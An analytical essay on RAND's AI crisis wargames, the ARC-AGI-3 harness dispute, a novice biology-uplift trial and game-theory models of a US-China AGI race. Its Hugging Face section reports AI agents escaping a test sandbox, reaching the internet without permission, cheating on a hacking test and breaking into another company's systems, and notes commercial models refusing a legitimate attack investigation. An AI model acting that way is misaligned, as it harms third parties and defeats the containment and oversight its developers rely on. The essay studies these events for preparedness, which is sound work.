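In Intelligence Rising, another tabletop game about AI, players act for rival states and AI developers in a race. Its facilitators have drawn lessons from 43 games. That is several times the number of games behind any single-scenario report for which RAND gives a number, but the lessons also depend on who played and on the rules the designers wrote.

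RAND recognises many of these limits. Girven says the goal is preparedness, not prediction. Smith and colleagues call their findings an "initial view" and their list of capabilities incomplete. They plan to judge which policies are best only after running a scenario enough times to identify trends. Girven more ambitiously suggests that the exercises are beginning to show how the quality of decisions changes as technology speeds up. To measure that, RAND would need a standard for a good decision, which is hard to set for a crisis that has never happened.

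Other kinds of evidence can make up for some of the exercises' weaknesses. *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* (Cibralic, Predd and Girven, 2026) combines observations from five tabletop exercises with a literature review and interviews with people in business and civil society. A need that appears in all three sources is less likely to be a product of one scenario.

RAND also plans to change the exercises. In future runs of Robot Insurgency, players might be able to identify the attacker quickly, or might receive a finished playbook to criticise. This could be much more informative than repeating the original version. If RAND randomly assigned similar groups to play with or without quick attribution, it could see whether having it changed what they recommended, but not whether it would work against a real attack.

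## Exercises about Chinese progress towards AGI

The first report from the Day After AGI exercises covers Two Moonshots, a scenario in which US intelligence agencies say that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on a crash programme to reach AGI within 12 months. The players act as the president's senior security advisers and have to respond without knowing whether the programme will succeed.

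### Two Moonshots

The briefing leaves uncertain whether the party made the decision and whether $200 billion can produce AGI in a year. A well-placed source in Beijing could settle the first question, but the second is technical, and even the leaders who set the deadline may not know the answer. Predd and colleagues report that the players saw they had to judge whether the timeline was technically feasible. If it wasn't, the United States might take serious risks to beat a programme that was going to fail anyway. In Girven's summary of the scenario, China announces the programme, which would also raise the possibility that Beijing wanted to alarm Washington.

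The players also debated what was holding American AI companies back. They often favoured capital investment and looser energy regulation, and they saw opportunities to give laboratories access to proprietary, sensitive or even classified data. A laboratory could receive data within days, but a new power station usually takes longer than the 12 months in the scenario, and money helps only if there are more chips to buy. Sharing classified data is risky, however, because China could steal it if AI companies cannot keep out sophisticated state hackers.

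In the second turn, a leading American AI company asks for direct government support after crossing a performance threshold that it claims represents AGI. If the company is right, the United States has already won the race that worried the players in the first turn, at least by that definition. But the company wants help, so it has a reason to exaggerate. Wrongly believing the claim would commit the government to one firm and give Beijing new cause for alarm, while wrongly dismissing it might leave an extremely powerful system without adequate protection.

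The players therefore wanted the government to understand the most advanced AI systems, both at home and abroad, and to have a framework for dealing with the companies that develop them. Without one, officials and executives would have to negotiate the terms of their cooperation in the middle of the crisis, when the company might be the only party that understood what it had built.

### Acceleration or an understanding with Beijing

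Players' recommendations depended on which danger worried them most. Those who saw falling behind China as a bigger threat than AI's danger to humanity recommended countering Chinese progress or speeding up American progress. Those who emphasised safety recommended seeking an understanding with Beijing, even if that meant giving up some of the American advantage, in the hope of making humanity safer in the long run.

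The two groups could have agreed on every probability and still disagreed about what to do. Suppose a US crash programme would lower the chance of China getting AGI first from 40 to 25 per cent but raise the chance of a catastrophic accident or war by 2 percentage points. The programme would be worthwhile unless the catastrophe was more than 7.5 times as bad as China getting AGI first. Someone who thought the catastrophe could mean human extinction would easily judge it to be worse than that, but someone who expected the leader to dominate the world for decades, and thought the likely accidents were serious but survivable, might not.

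Predd and colleagues found that players' beliefs about a first-mover advantage affected how seriously they considered options that might help American AI but make relations with China less stable. If the United States could catch up within months, coming second would do it little harm, and a crash programme would be hard to justify. Players wanted the government to be able to assess quickly whether the advantage would last. Testing the company's model could only partly answer this, because the outcome would also depend on how fast others could copy the model, what the leader did with its lead and how rivals could retaliate. Analysts could study much of that before any company claimed to have AGI.

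The players' recommendations also depended on how much time they thought they had, and so on what they meant by AGI. A delay of a few weeks could seem disastrous to someone who expects AGI to improve itself rapidly. Someone who means a system that does most office work well might expect the armed forces to take years to adopt it, which would leave time for normal decision-making. Believers in a first-mover advantage wanted an aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. Those procedures let sceptics question a company's claim or an intelligence estimate, so bypassing them in the mistaken belief that there was no time could remove the best opportunity to correct that belief.

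A large first-mover advantage would give Beijing equal reason to fear an American crash programme, so acceleration would be most dangerous when its potential benefit was greatest. Supporters of acceleration could reply that an entente would also be risky, because the two governments would have to negotiate it within a year and neither could easily check that the other was complying. This is a serious objection to relying on an entente alone, but not to starting talks.

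The second turn improves the prospects for talks in one way, because a country that already has AGI can offer to slow down without giving up its lead. But Beijing would take the offer seriously only if it believed the American company's claim. Washington might therefore need evidence it could show a rival, which is harder to provide than evidence that satisfies its own experts.

Two Moonshots cannot show how Beijing would react to any of this, because RAND wrote the second turn in advance. RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) introduces another game, Breakwater, to investigate when the two countries might use cyberattacks or military force to slow each other's progress. It also examines how beliefs about the pace of AI development, which divided the players in Two Moonshots, affect the countries' willingness to take risks.

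### Cyber Surprise

Cyber Surprise begins with the discovery that China already has an advanced AI system for cyber work. RAND ran six sessions of the scenario in 2025 with its own analysts, outside experts and, in some cases, former senior national security officials. *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*, an article in the newsletter Faster, Please!, describes the sessions.

US intelligence learns of LING MAO, a Chinese system that automates software engineering, including finding and repairing security flaws. As China begins using it to fix flaws at unprecedented speed, the United States starts to lose its long-standing access to Chinese networks, which depended on those flaws. This is a severe loss for American intelligence, but China has so far only secured its own computers, as any competent government with such a system would.

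Over the following week, cyberattacks hit American manufacturers, banks and telecommunications companies. Taiwan suffers crippling cyber disruptions just before a major typhoon, which threatens its semiconductor production and communications. The evidence points to Beijing but is not conclusive. The culprit could instead be an AI system that its operators no longer control, or a third party taking advantage of the confusion.

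Many players wanted to sabotage LING MAO or exploit the remaining access to Chinese networks before it disappeared. Others suggested an intelligence operation to obtain the model. Several described the choice as "use it or lose it". They feared a lasting shift in the balance of power, which could justify acting despite the risk of retaliation.

Waiting seemed so harmful because the United States could lose its access quickly. If, for example, LING MAO closed a tenth of the remaining American access points each day, about 48 per cent would be left after one week and 23 per cent after two. If investigators needed two weeks to identify the attacker, the United States would have lost more than three-quarters of its access by then. But using the access also tends to destroy it. Chinese defenders would learn from sabotage which flaws to fix next, and the United States could lose the intelligence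 that might have identified the attacker.

The right response also depends heavily on who was responsible. If a third party carried out the attacks, sabotaging LING MAO would start a conflict with a country that had not attacked. If LING MAO was out of control, sabotage might stop it but might also damage the systems its operators needed to regain control. Washington would probably do better to contact Beijing first. RAND later included Cyber Surprise among the five scenarios in its study of loss of control.

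Obtaining the model would help in all three cases, because Americans could learn what it could do and perhaps use it to repair their own networks. But the operation would take time, and Chinese defenders who detected it might think an attack had begun.

The players lacked reliable intelligence about LING MAO. They also did not know how far comparable American models had progressed, though this should be much easier to find out because American companies develop them. If one of those companies already had an equally good system, there would be less reason to fear a permanent Chinese advantage, and the best immediate response might be to use that system to repair American networks.

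Players repeatedly asked for playbooks for protecting critical infrastructure, managing economic disruption and coordinating with allies. A playbook for allies would have to address how much to disclose. The best early evidence of LING MAO's power is the loss of American access to Chinese networks, so properly warning Taiwan or Japan could mean revealing how deeply the United States had penetrated those networks. Warning American banks and telephone companies would raise the same problem. Secrecy would become less valuable as LING MAO closed off the access, although the same methods might still work in other countries. Officials could decide in advance what they were willing to reveal and to whom, because that decision does not depend on who carried out the attack.

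CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes a later exercise that the Washington think tank held in July 2026 with members of two House committees. A bipartisan group played the US government, and an AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations played Beijing. An opponent that reacts to the players' choices could show some drawbacks of "use it or lose it" that a prepared second turn cannot. But its reactions would be only as realistic as its training material, and past operations may be a poor guide to how Beijing would behave with a system like LING MAO.

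### Common demands and scenario effects

Some of the players' demands appear in both exercises, while others follow directly from the crisis that RAND gave them.

| What players wanted | Where it came up | What in the scenario encouraged it |
|---|---|---|
| Better knowledge of advanced AI at home and abroad | Both | The briefings left Chinese and American capabilities uncertain |
| Aggressive action before an opportunity passed | Both, among some players | China's 12-month deadline; the disappearing access to its networks |
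| Money, energy and data for American laboratories | Two Moonshots | A race in which American companies faced bottlenecks |
| A framework for dealing with AI companies | Two Moonshots | A company's request for government support |
| Plans for infrastructure, the economy and allies | Cyber Surprise | Attacks on American industries and Taiwan |

The call for better information has the widest support. Girven lists credible technical verification and rapid analysis of AI threats among the common themes of Two Moonshots. Exercises about quite different crises led to similar recommendations. In RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games*, China exploits American anger about AI and lost jobs, then physically attacks AI infrastructure. After seven of these games, RAND recommended that the government improve its knowledge of frontier AI development and its ability to identify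 attackers quickly. RAND's study of economic and societal impacts called for the government to evaluate frontier systems independently instead of relying on laboratories' own reports.

These results do not independently confirm one another. RAND used the same basic format each time and, in its after-action reports, looks for the capabilities and playbooks that players need. Predd and Smith also helped write the reports on both Two Moonshots and Robot Insurgency. More importantly, RAND withholds information from players in every scenario, so it is not surprising that they ask for it. Their requests deserve to be taken seriously mainly because officials would lack the same information in a real crisis.

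Players' willingness to act aggressively is harder to interpret because each scenario gives them a reason to think they will lose something important if they wait. RAND could test the effect of that pressure by giving similar groups a version of Two Moonshots in which China expects to need five years, or a version of Cyber Surprise in which American access shrinks slowly. If players still wanted to accelerate or attack, their recommendations would seem to depend more on their view of China than on the deadline.

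### GPT-6 Astra and the problem of verification

A real case in September 2026 resembled the second turn of Two Moonshots. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, welcomed people to "the AGI era". The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* reports that OpenAI was planning a stock market listing and that cheaper Chinese models were affecting arguments about its value. OpenAI had a clear interest in people believing that AGI had arrived, although it did not need a government rescue.

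Much of the discussion concerned ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar turn-based games that come without instructions. A player has to explore each game, work out its rules and goal, and then plan how to win. Humans can solve all of them. ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the test, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra's best result was 62.7 per cent in one setup and 99.9 per cent in another.

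The difference came from the harness, the software that connects a model to a test. With ARC Prize's Standard harness, Astra could carry forward only what it wrote in its visible notes during the game. The Provider Adapter harness used features designed by OpenAI to also preserve Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations.

With the Standard harness, Astra's score varied from 17.5 to 62.7 per cent depending on how much reasoning it did. With the Provider Adapter, it was never below 96.7 per cent, even on the lowest reasoning setting.

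Many people then compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with the 7.8 per cent scored by GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. As The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains, the two scores came from different harnesses. Sol's came from the Standard harness. The Next Web had made the same comparison in its launch coverage.

Using the Standard harness for both models reduced the gap from about 92 percentage points to 55. Astra was still far ahead, but about 40 per cent of the apparent gap came from changing the test conditions for only one model.

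This episode supports the players' demand for verification, but it also shows that verification has several parts. Confirming the score was the easiest, because an outside organisation had a test ready and OpenAI cooperated. OpenAI's launch announcement already included a comment from Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize. A government could do something similar with a small expert team, but doing so with LING MAO would be much harder because Beijing would not provide access to the model or to the software that helped it perform at its best.

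Even with the company's cooperation, officials would have to choose the right test conditions. They should use the same harness for an American model and a Chinese one if they want to compare them, but give a model the best tools its owner could provide if they want to find out how dangerous or useful it could be. When Astra could write and run its own code in another setup, it built programs to solve mazes and predict guards' movements. ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools. An enemy would also face that combination in a conflict, so an intelligence agency that tested a rival's model only with a basic harness could badly underestimate it.

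The two scores did not settle whether Astra was AGI. OpenAI quoted Kamradt's statement that Astra had effectively reached human parity on the benchmark. He based this on Astra taking fewer actions than the median human on 96 per cent of levels with the Provider Adapter. But ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and says a future AGI should be able to solve ARC-AGI-3 with the Standard harness, which Astra did not do. ARC Prize did not claim that Astra was AGI. It had said in advance that a near-perfect score would not prove this, because the games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike much of the real world.

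The president's advisers in Two Moonshots would also need to know whether Astra could give the United States a lasting advantage, help an enemy attack American networks or improve itself without much human help, and neither score shows this. A government could act too late if it waited for experts to agree on what counts as AGI, or too soon if it accepted a company's chosen threshold. It would do better to decide beforehand which abilities would change its policy and test for those directly. To test for the danger in Cyber Surprise, it could have a model attack and repair a realistic network while skilled defenders tried to stop it.

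## Exercises about uncontrolled AI, engineered viruses and civil society

In Robot Insurgency, the attackers are AI agents that no government controls, though China is again a suspect. Smith and colleagues ran the scenario four times over two months, starting in spring 2025, and set it in late 2025 or early 2026. They focused on loss of control because people often describe it as a very large danger, although it is unclear what form it would take.

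### An attack with three suspects

In the first turn, players learn that other countries report similar attacks, but not who is responsible. Players in every run tried to determine who was responsible, because the most effective responses to the different suspects were mutually exclusive.

If China was responsible, players regarded the attack as an act of war and wanted a response forceful enough to stop Beijing from making a move elsewhere, for instance in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, the United States might need a broad coalition, preferably including China. A rogue AI would require even closer cooperation, because the two countries would have to lock down their networks quickly to stop the agents from spreading. Washington could hardly send forces towards Taiwan while asking for Beijing's help. If it mobilised first, Chinese officials might suspect that a later request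 to lock down their networks was a trick.

However, the president would not need to be certain who was responsible. Suppose that confronting China over an attack it did not commit would do 100 units of harm, mostly through lost cooperation, and that asking for its help after an attack it did commit would do 60. Confrontation is the better choice only if China is more than 62.5 per cent likely to be responsible. Even evidence that raised the estimate from 10 to 40 per cent would not change the decision.

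Waiting for a better estimate is also risky. Players in all four runs worried about further attacks and said this uncertainty would push them towards more aggressive responses and disruptive preventive measures. A government that feared another attack more than a mistaken attribution might act against the wrong country.

Players therefore looked for "no-regret" measures that would make sense whoever was responsible. They suggested strengthening the cyber defences of critical infrastructure and military command systems, isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. Strengthening cyber defences fits the "no-regret" description best, since isolating a data centre that turned out to be clean might needlessly cut off a bank or a hospital.

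Players wanted to know who had made or owned the agents and, separately, whether the attack was deliberate, so attribution involved more than choosing among three suspects. If a Chinese laboratory lost control of its own agents, for example, China would be the source of the attack and probably also the most useful partner in stopping it.

### What the players wanted to have ready

Many players thought the United States currently lacked the capabilities to cope with such an attack, and Smith and colleagues identify three priorities. The first is the ability to analyse AI quickly. Officials would need to capture copies of the agents, study them, and work out where they came from and how to stop them. Players were unsure who should do this. Most of the expertise is in private companies, so the government might need an arrangement with AI laboratories. It would also depend on the owners of the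 affected networks for information about what the agents were doing.

In the second turn the agents do not communicate, and nobody knows what they are trying to achieve. Players wanted to better understand a rogue agent's motives, partly so that they could try to talk to it. They also wanted a way to strike back at the agents but did not know which of the options they discussed would work.

The second priority is resilient infrastructure. Players expected the agents to have damaged or infiltrated systems such as finance, food and health care, perhaps beyond repair, so they wanted clean backups to switch to. The third is a detailed plan, written before the crisis, for finding, tracking and shutting down compromised machines. Many of the machines might be imports, so the plan would have to include foreign manufacturers. Some players thought that any off switch would have to be a physical part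 of the machine. In two runs, players also worried about security and civil rights. A switch that lets the government stop every driverless car in a city would attract hackers, and a government could abuse it.

Some of the demands conflict. In every run, at least some players wanted to keep developing AI for cyber defence during the attack. This requires data centres that others might want to isolate, so a plan would have to specify which ones stay on. Players also wanted to set up a back channel to Beijing about rogue AI in advance, and to have ways to deter China and other states from exploiting the chaos. Without the back channel, Beijing could easily mistake a deterrent move for preparations to attack.

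The two groups that discussed the public agreed that the government would need a communication plan, but disagreed about what it should ask people to do. Some players favoured a kind of civil defence, in which civilians might destroy dangerous machines. Others replied that people might wreck equipment needed for the recovery and make the crisis worse.

Many players concluded that if a rogue AI was responsible, an effective response might be nearly impossible. Their conclusion is a good reason to prepare early, but it also reflects RAND's decision to let the agents spread around the world before the second turn. A version in which the agents had reached only a few data centres would better test whether rapid analysis or a shutdown plan could help.

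### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, shortly after the date RAND had chosen for its fictional attack, AI agents carried out a real one. OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, with some of the usual safeguards turned off, when the agents got out of their closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the main dates.

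| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after the agents' activity crashes an internal service |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual activity on OpenAI's own systems starts an investigation |
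| 20 July | OpenAI connects that activity to Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report |

The public learned who was responsible five days after the disclosure and ten days after the break-in began. RAND's interval of about a week between attack and attribution was therefore realistic, if slightly optimistic. But the real investigators answered the questions in a different order from the players. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) already identified the attacker as an autonomous AI system, but the company did not know which model was behind it. It could not tell whether someone had bypassed a commercial model's safeguards or used an open-weight model that had none.

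Hugging Face and OpenAI each held part of the evidence. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the agents took tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend, and that Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. Those records showed what the intruder had done. OpenAI had records of its own tests and of the reasoning its models wrote as they worked, so it could establish whose agents they were and what they were looking for. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that the two companies' first accounts of how the agents got in differed materially.

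Hugging Face reported the intrusion to the police, but the developer identified the source. This supports the players' view that the government would need help from AI laboratories. It also shows how much the response would depend on a laboratory noticing that its own agents were responsible and being willing to admit it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several earlier signs. The leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board that another team had seen in May.

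OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, two independent groups that study AI risks, to analyse the incident, but Fortune (2026) reports that the company limited them to events between 7 and 13 July. That period covers the break-in but not the missed warnings in May or the security incident on 5 July, so the public has to rely mainly on OpenAI's account of those.

Hugging Face also had trouble using AI to investigate. It first tried leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish analysing an attack from planning one. The company then ran an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, on its own computers and did in hours what it said would usually take days. It advises defenders to choose and check such a model before they need it. A government that planned to rely on laboratories for rapid analysis would have to settle in advance which safeguards the laboratories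 would lift, and for whom. OpenAI lifted safeguards for Hugging Face only after the attack.

The real attack was much milder than the fictional one. Nobody is known to have died. Hugging Face found unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with its public models and datasets. The agents were only trying to find answers to the hacking test they were taking. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

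However, the agents' narrow aim did not limit what they did to pursue it. Most of them had already obtained a correct answer by cheating, but they kept attacking Hugging Face for days because they expected the test to check how they had found it. OpenAI's version of the test did not check this, so the continued attacks did not improve their scores. Officials who knew only the test's actual rules and that the agents wanted to pass could not have predicted that the attacks would continue.

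People also kept more control than in the scenario. OpenAI (2026) says it deactivated and encrypted the main model responsible and restricted access to it. The incident was a case of misalignment and failed containment, but not a lasting loss of control, because the company could still shut the model down. The shutdown took time, and agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

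OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot". The incident is good evidence that agents can break into another organisation without being instructed to, and that the victim may be unable to tell whose agents they are. It is much weaker evidence that uncontrolled agents could spread worldwide, as they do in the second turn of Robot Insurgency.

### Viral Uplift

Viral Uplift is about people misusing AI to create biological threats. Besides the accidental pandemic, Shenk and colleagues included a race among several governments and other groups to acquire similar weapons.

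The players' recommendations depended partly on whether they saw AI as a "force multiplier" or a "game changer" for biological threats. Suppose 20 groups already have the necessary experts, and AI doubles each group's chance of success from 1 to 2 per cent. The expected number of successes rises from 0.2 to 0.4. If AI instead gives 20,000 untrained people a 1 in 10,000 chance each, the expected number is 2. Intelligence agencies could perhaps watch 20 groups, but not 20,000 individuals.

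This affects another question the players debated, whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on the people and states most likely to misuse them. Watching particular groups makes most sense if AI mainly helps those who are already capable. Restricting models matters more if AI helps almost anyone, but restrictions work only as long as no equally capable model is freely available. Players also discussed how restricting models for security can conflict with scientific and commercial progress. This conflict would be especially sharp in a pandemic, when researchers might want the same models for work on treatments.

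Players also had to consider when a rival's biological programme would justify threats or force. Deterrence is difficult in this scenario because the pandemic begins with an accident. A threat of retaliation may persuade a government not to release a virus deliberately, but it does little to prevent a leak. It could also encourage the government to hide a leak, which would delay other countries' response.

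The players' highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning. They also wanted to monitor the spread of the weapons and to strengthen intelligence and counterintelligence. Early warning is close to a no-regret measure, because it is useful whether an outbreak is natural, accidental or deliberate, and whether or not AI was involved. But the scenario encourages this choice, because once a virus has escaped, players naturally wish they had detected it sooner. A scenario that began a year before the accident might have made them more interested in prevention. Surveillance would also do nothing to slow the race for similar weapons.

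### The trial with 153 novices

The best test of whether AI gives untrained people dangerous laboratory skills is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, February 2026). The study randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading language models of the time, with the filters for dangerous requests switched off. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, both groups attempted laboratory tasks that together model the process of making a virus.

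Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, and its members tended to get further before they failed. Hong and colleagues pooled the results after the trial and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

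Many specialists had expected a larger effect. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virology experts and 30 superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. Respondents forecast completion rates for the core tasks of 12 per cent without AI and 27 per cent with it. Expectations were high partly because models did so well on written tests. METR (2026) notes that OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94 per cent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties.

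AI also helps novices a great deal with tasks done entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with language models did better than both novices with only the internet and experts. The laboratory trial shows that this advantage does not automatically carry over to physical work. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, possibly because a demonstration teaches some manual skills better than text does. In the task where the researchers could check, people who used the models more were no more likely to succeed.

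But the trial was too small to rule out a moderate effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19 and 40 per cent, but the actual rates were much lower, which left few completions to compare. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, a trial like this would have had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting the effect, compared with 73 per cent if AI had tripled them. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, by Active Site, which ran the trial, says the result gives "some confidence there was not a large effect". That is fair if "large" means roughly a tripling of the odds, but not if it means a doubling.

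The result is much weaker evidence about newer models. The most recent ones in the trial came out in August 2025, near the end of the study. Models sometimes held participants back with wrong answers, and Hong and colleagues note that newer specialised tools make fewer such errors. Users will also become more skilled at getting help from AI. But better answers may not solve problems caused by a lack of hands-on practice, so progress on written tests is a poor guide to how much the result would change. The researchers warn against using the result as a worst-case estimate. To get a current figure, a government would have to repeat the trial with current models, preferably with more participants or easier tasks.

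The trial also tested only part of what Viral Uplift assumes. It gave participants a working laboratory and separate tasks, whereas someone acting alone would have to obtain the equipment and combine all the steps. The trial offers some evidence against the view that AI had already greatly increased what novices could do by mid-2025, but almost none about states or groups with trained scientists, which are also in the race in RAND's scenario and might use AI very differently.

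### Business and civil society

According to the description Society Speaks posted, players in the Business and Civil Society exercise led organisations outside government instead of advising the president. A company director or union leader cannot mobilise the armed forces or negotiate with Beijing, so the exercise focuses on what organisations can do within their own powers.

Cibralic and colleagues set out those possibilities in more detail in June 2026. They doubt that governments alone can manage the risks in time, because private companies do most of the advanced AI work and the technology changes faster than regulation. They propose three roles for business and civil society. AI developers and large users should manage technical and operational risks. Buyers, investors and insurers should reward safer companies. Employers, unions, charities and community organisations should help people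 through job losses and other shocks, and provide information the public can trust.

The players in the security exercises wanted tools for a government already under attack, such as rapid attribution, emergency shutdowns and a way to communicate with Beijing. The measures for business and civil society are mostly routines to start before anything goes wrong. For example, a small company could name an executive responsible for AI, list the systems it uses, assess which uses are risky, and make sure that people can override important decisions. These measures also focus much more on jobs and retraining, whereas the Robot Insurgency players considered the economy mainly by asking what damage their emergency measures might do.

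The priorities differ partly because the exercises gave people different jobs, but they also complement each other. For example, companies that keep lists of their AI systems could quickly tell officials where the dangerous machines are. Developers could also maintain formal routes for passing warnings to senior staff. One OpenAI team saw the message board in May, and such a route might have brought it to the attention of the people who handled the July outage.

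Commercial pressure may be harder to rely on. Buyers and insurers can reward safety only if they can see how safe a company is, and buyers have a strong reason to reward it only when an accident would harm them. OpenAI says the July attack did not affect its customers' data or the performance of its products. The main outside victim was Hugging Face, so a customer who cared only about its own losses would have had little reason to demand better containment. An insurer that covered OpenAI for damage to other companies would have had a much stronger reason.

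## Models of the race between the United States and China

All the players in Two Moonshots advised the US president. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, treats the rival country as a player too. RAND researchers have used it to work out when two countries would race towards AGI even though both would be better off if neither did.

### The prisoner's dilemma

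Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the game behind this work at RAND in 1950, and the mathematician Albert Tucker later named it the prisoner's dilemma. In the game, the police question two suspects in separate rooms. If both stay silent, each serves one year in prison. If only one betrays the other, the betrayer goes free and the silent one serves ten years. If they betray each other, each serves five years.

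Each suspect does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does. A suspect who betrays goes free instead of serving one year if the other stays silent, and serves five years instead of ten if the other also betrays. Two rational suspects therefore serve five years each, although they would have served only one each if both had stayed silent. Promising to stay silent would not help, because each would still gain by breaking the promise.

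Game theorists call betrayal a dominant strategy here because it is the best reply to anything the other player does. Mutual betrayal is also a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither player can do better by changing only their own choice.

### One prize and a shared risk

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) applies the game to two countries, such as the United States and China. Each country chooses, without knowing the other's choice, between a baseline programme and an accelerated one that puts less effort into reducing risk. Exactly one of them then develops AGI. The outcome depends on four quantities.

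| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| A | Value of AGI to the country that develops it first |
| B | Value to the other country, which adopts it later |
| x | Chance that a baseline country gets there first when its rival accelerates (below one half) |
| c | Damage to each country if at least one of them accelerates |

If both countries make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning and expects 0.5A + 0.5B, minus c if they accelerate. A country that accelerates alone raises its chance from one half to 1 − x. It gains from doing so when

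(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c

In this model, a country always wants to accelerate if it expects its rival to. The damage will happen anyway, so joining in does no further harm and restores an even chance of winning.

When the inequality holds, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. When c is larger than the left-hand side, they are in a coordination game, in which mutual restraint is as stable as mutual acceleration and better for both. But each country holds back only if it trusts the other to do the same.

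Suppose, for illustration, that A is 100, B is 40 and x is 0.3. The gain from accelerating alone is 0.2 × 60, or 12, before subtracting the damage.

| Choices | Small shared risk (c = 5) | Larger shared risk (c = 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 70 each | 70 each |
| One accelerates | 77 for the accelerator, 53 for the other | 62 for the accelerator, 38 for the other |
| Both accelerate | 65 each | 50 each |

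With c at 5, a country that expects its rival to show restraint still gets more from accelerating (77) than from restraint (70), so both accelerate and end up with 65. With c at 20, accelerating against a restrained rival yields only 62, so the country prefers restraint. The preference switches when c passes 12. If c is an expected loss, a 2 per cent chance of a catastrophe in which each country loses 600 would be enough to reach that level.

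Abraham and colleagues summarise their result as a comparison between the benefits of being first and the risks of acceleration, which makes cooperation sound harder than it is in their equations. Because x cannot be negative, mutual restraint is always stable when the shared damage is greater than half the gap between A and B. In the example, damage worth a fifth of the gap is enough.

Just above that level, though, restraint requires great trust. In the example, a country should hold back only if it thinks the probability of its rival doing the same is greater than 12 divided by c. This threshold is 92 per cent when c is 13, 60 per cent when c is 20, and 10 per cent when c is 120. Better evidence that the shared risk is large can therefore partly replace trust.

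The claim that a country should always match an accelerating rival depends on a debatable assumption. In the study's payoff tables, both countries suffer the damage c whenever either accelerates, even if the cautious one gets AGI first. This is reasonable for damage from a war over the race, but less so for accidents with the AGI itself, since the study assumes that a baseline programme produces a safer kind. If the damage occurred only when an accelerating country won, a country in the example would do better to hold back even against an accelerating rival once c exceeded 40, because this would preserve a 30 per cent chance that the baseline programme won. The study calls its model "mathematically neutral", but another equally simple model would give a cautious government more reason to hold back.

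In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, which corresponds to the coordination game above, rather than a prisoner's dilemma. People who favour racing often assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that states care most about survival. Katzke and Futerman argue that the same assumptions imply that the race would be extremely dangerous, because it would raise the risks of great-power war, loss of control and damage to liberal democracy.

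In RAND's terms, c grows with the prize. If c were always at least a quarter of the gap between A and B, the example would never become a prisoner's dilemma, however valuable AGI was. Abraham and colleagues keep c separate from A and B, which they list as a limitation of their model. The link seems plausible for war and loss of control, since a more powerful system would be more frightening to a rival and harder to contain. But the threat to liberal democracy would hardly restrain Beijing, so it does not belong in c, which both countries share.

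### A race that lasts for years

Governments can change their policies as AI develops, so Abraham and colleagues also study a game with many rounds. In each round, AGI fails to arrive with probability *p*, in which case the countries collect that round's ordinary returns on their AI investments and play again. When AGI arrives, they receive the payoffs described above and the game ends. If *p* is 0.9, they collect ordinary returns for nine rounds on average before AGI arrives.

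Suppose each country chooses one policy and keeps it. Let C be a country's return per round if both hold back, and F its return if it accelerates alone. Mutual restraint is stable when

((1 − p) / p) × [(0.5 − x) × (A − B) − c] < C − F

In the example with c at 5 and *p* at 0.9, C would have to be about 0.8 higher than F. Restraint could bring higher returns if racing causes accidents or takes money away from useful products. But a racing country would often have better products to sell, which would make F larger than C. Even with c at 20, an extra return from racing of 0.9 a round would be enough to make a country abandon restraint, and at a *p* of 0.99, less than 0.1 would be enough. Ordinary commercial profit could thus break an agreement that fear of catastrophe would otherwise sustain, particularly while AGI still seemed far away.

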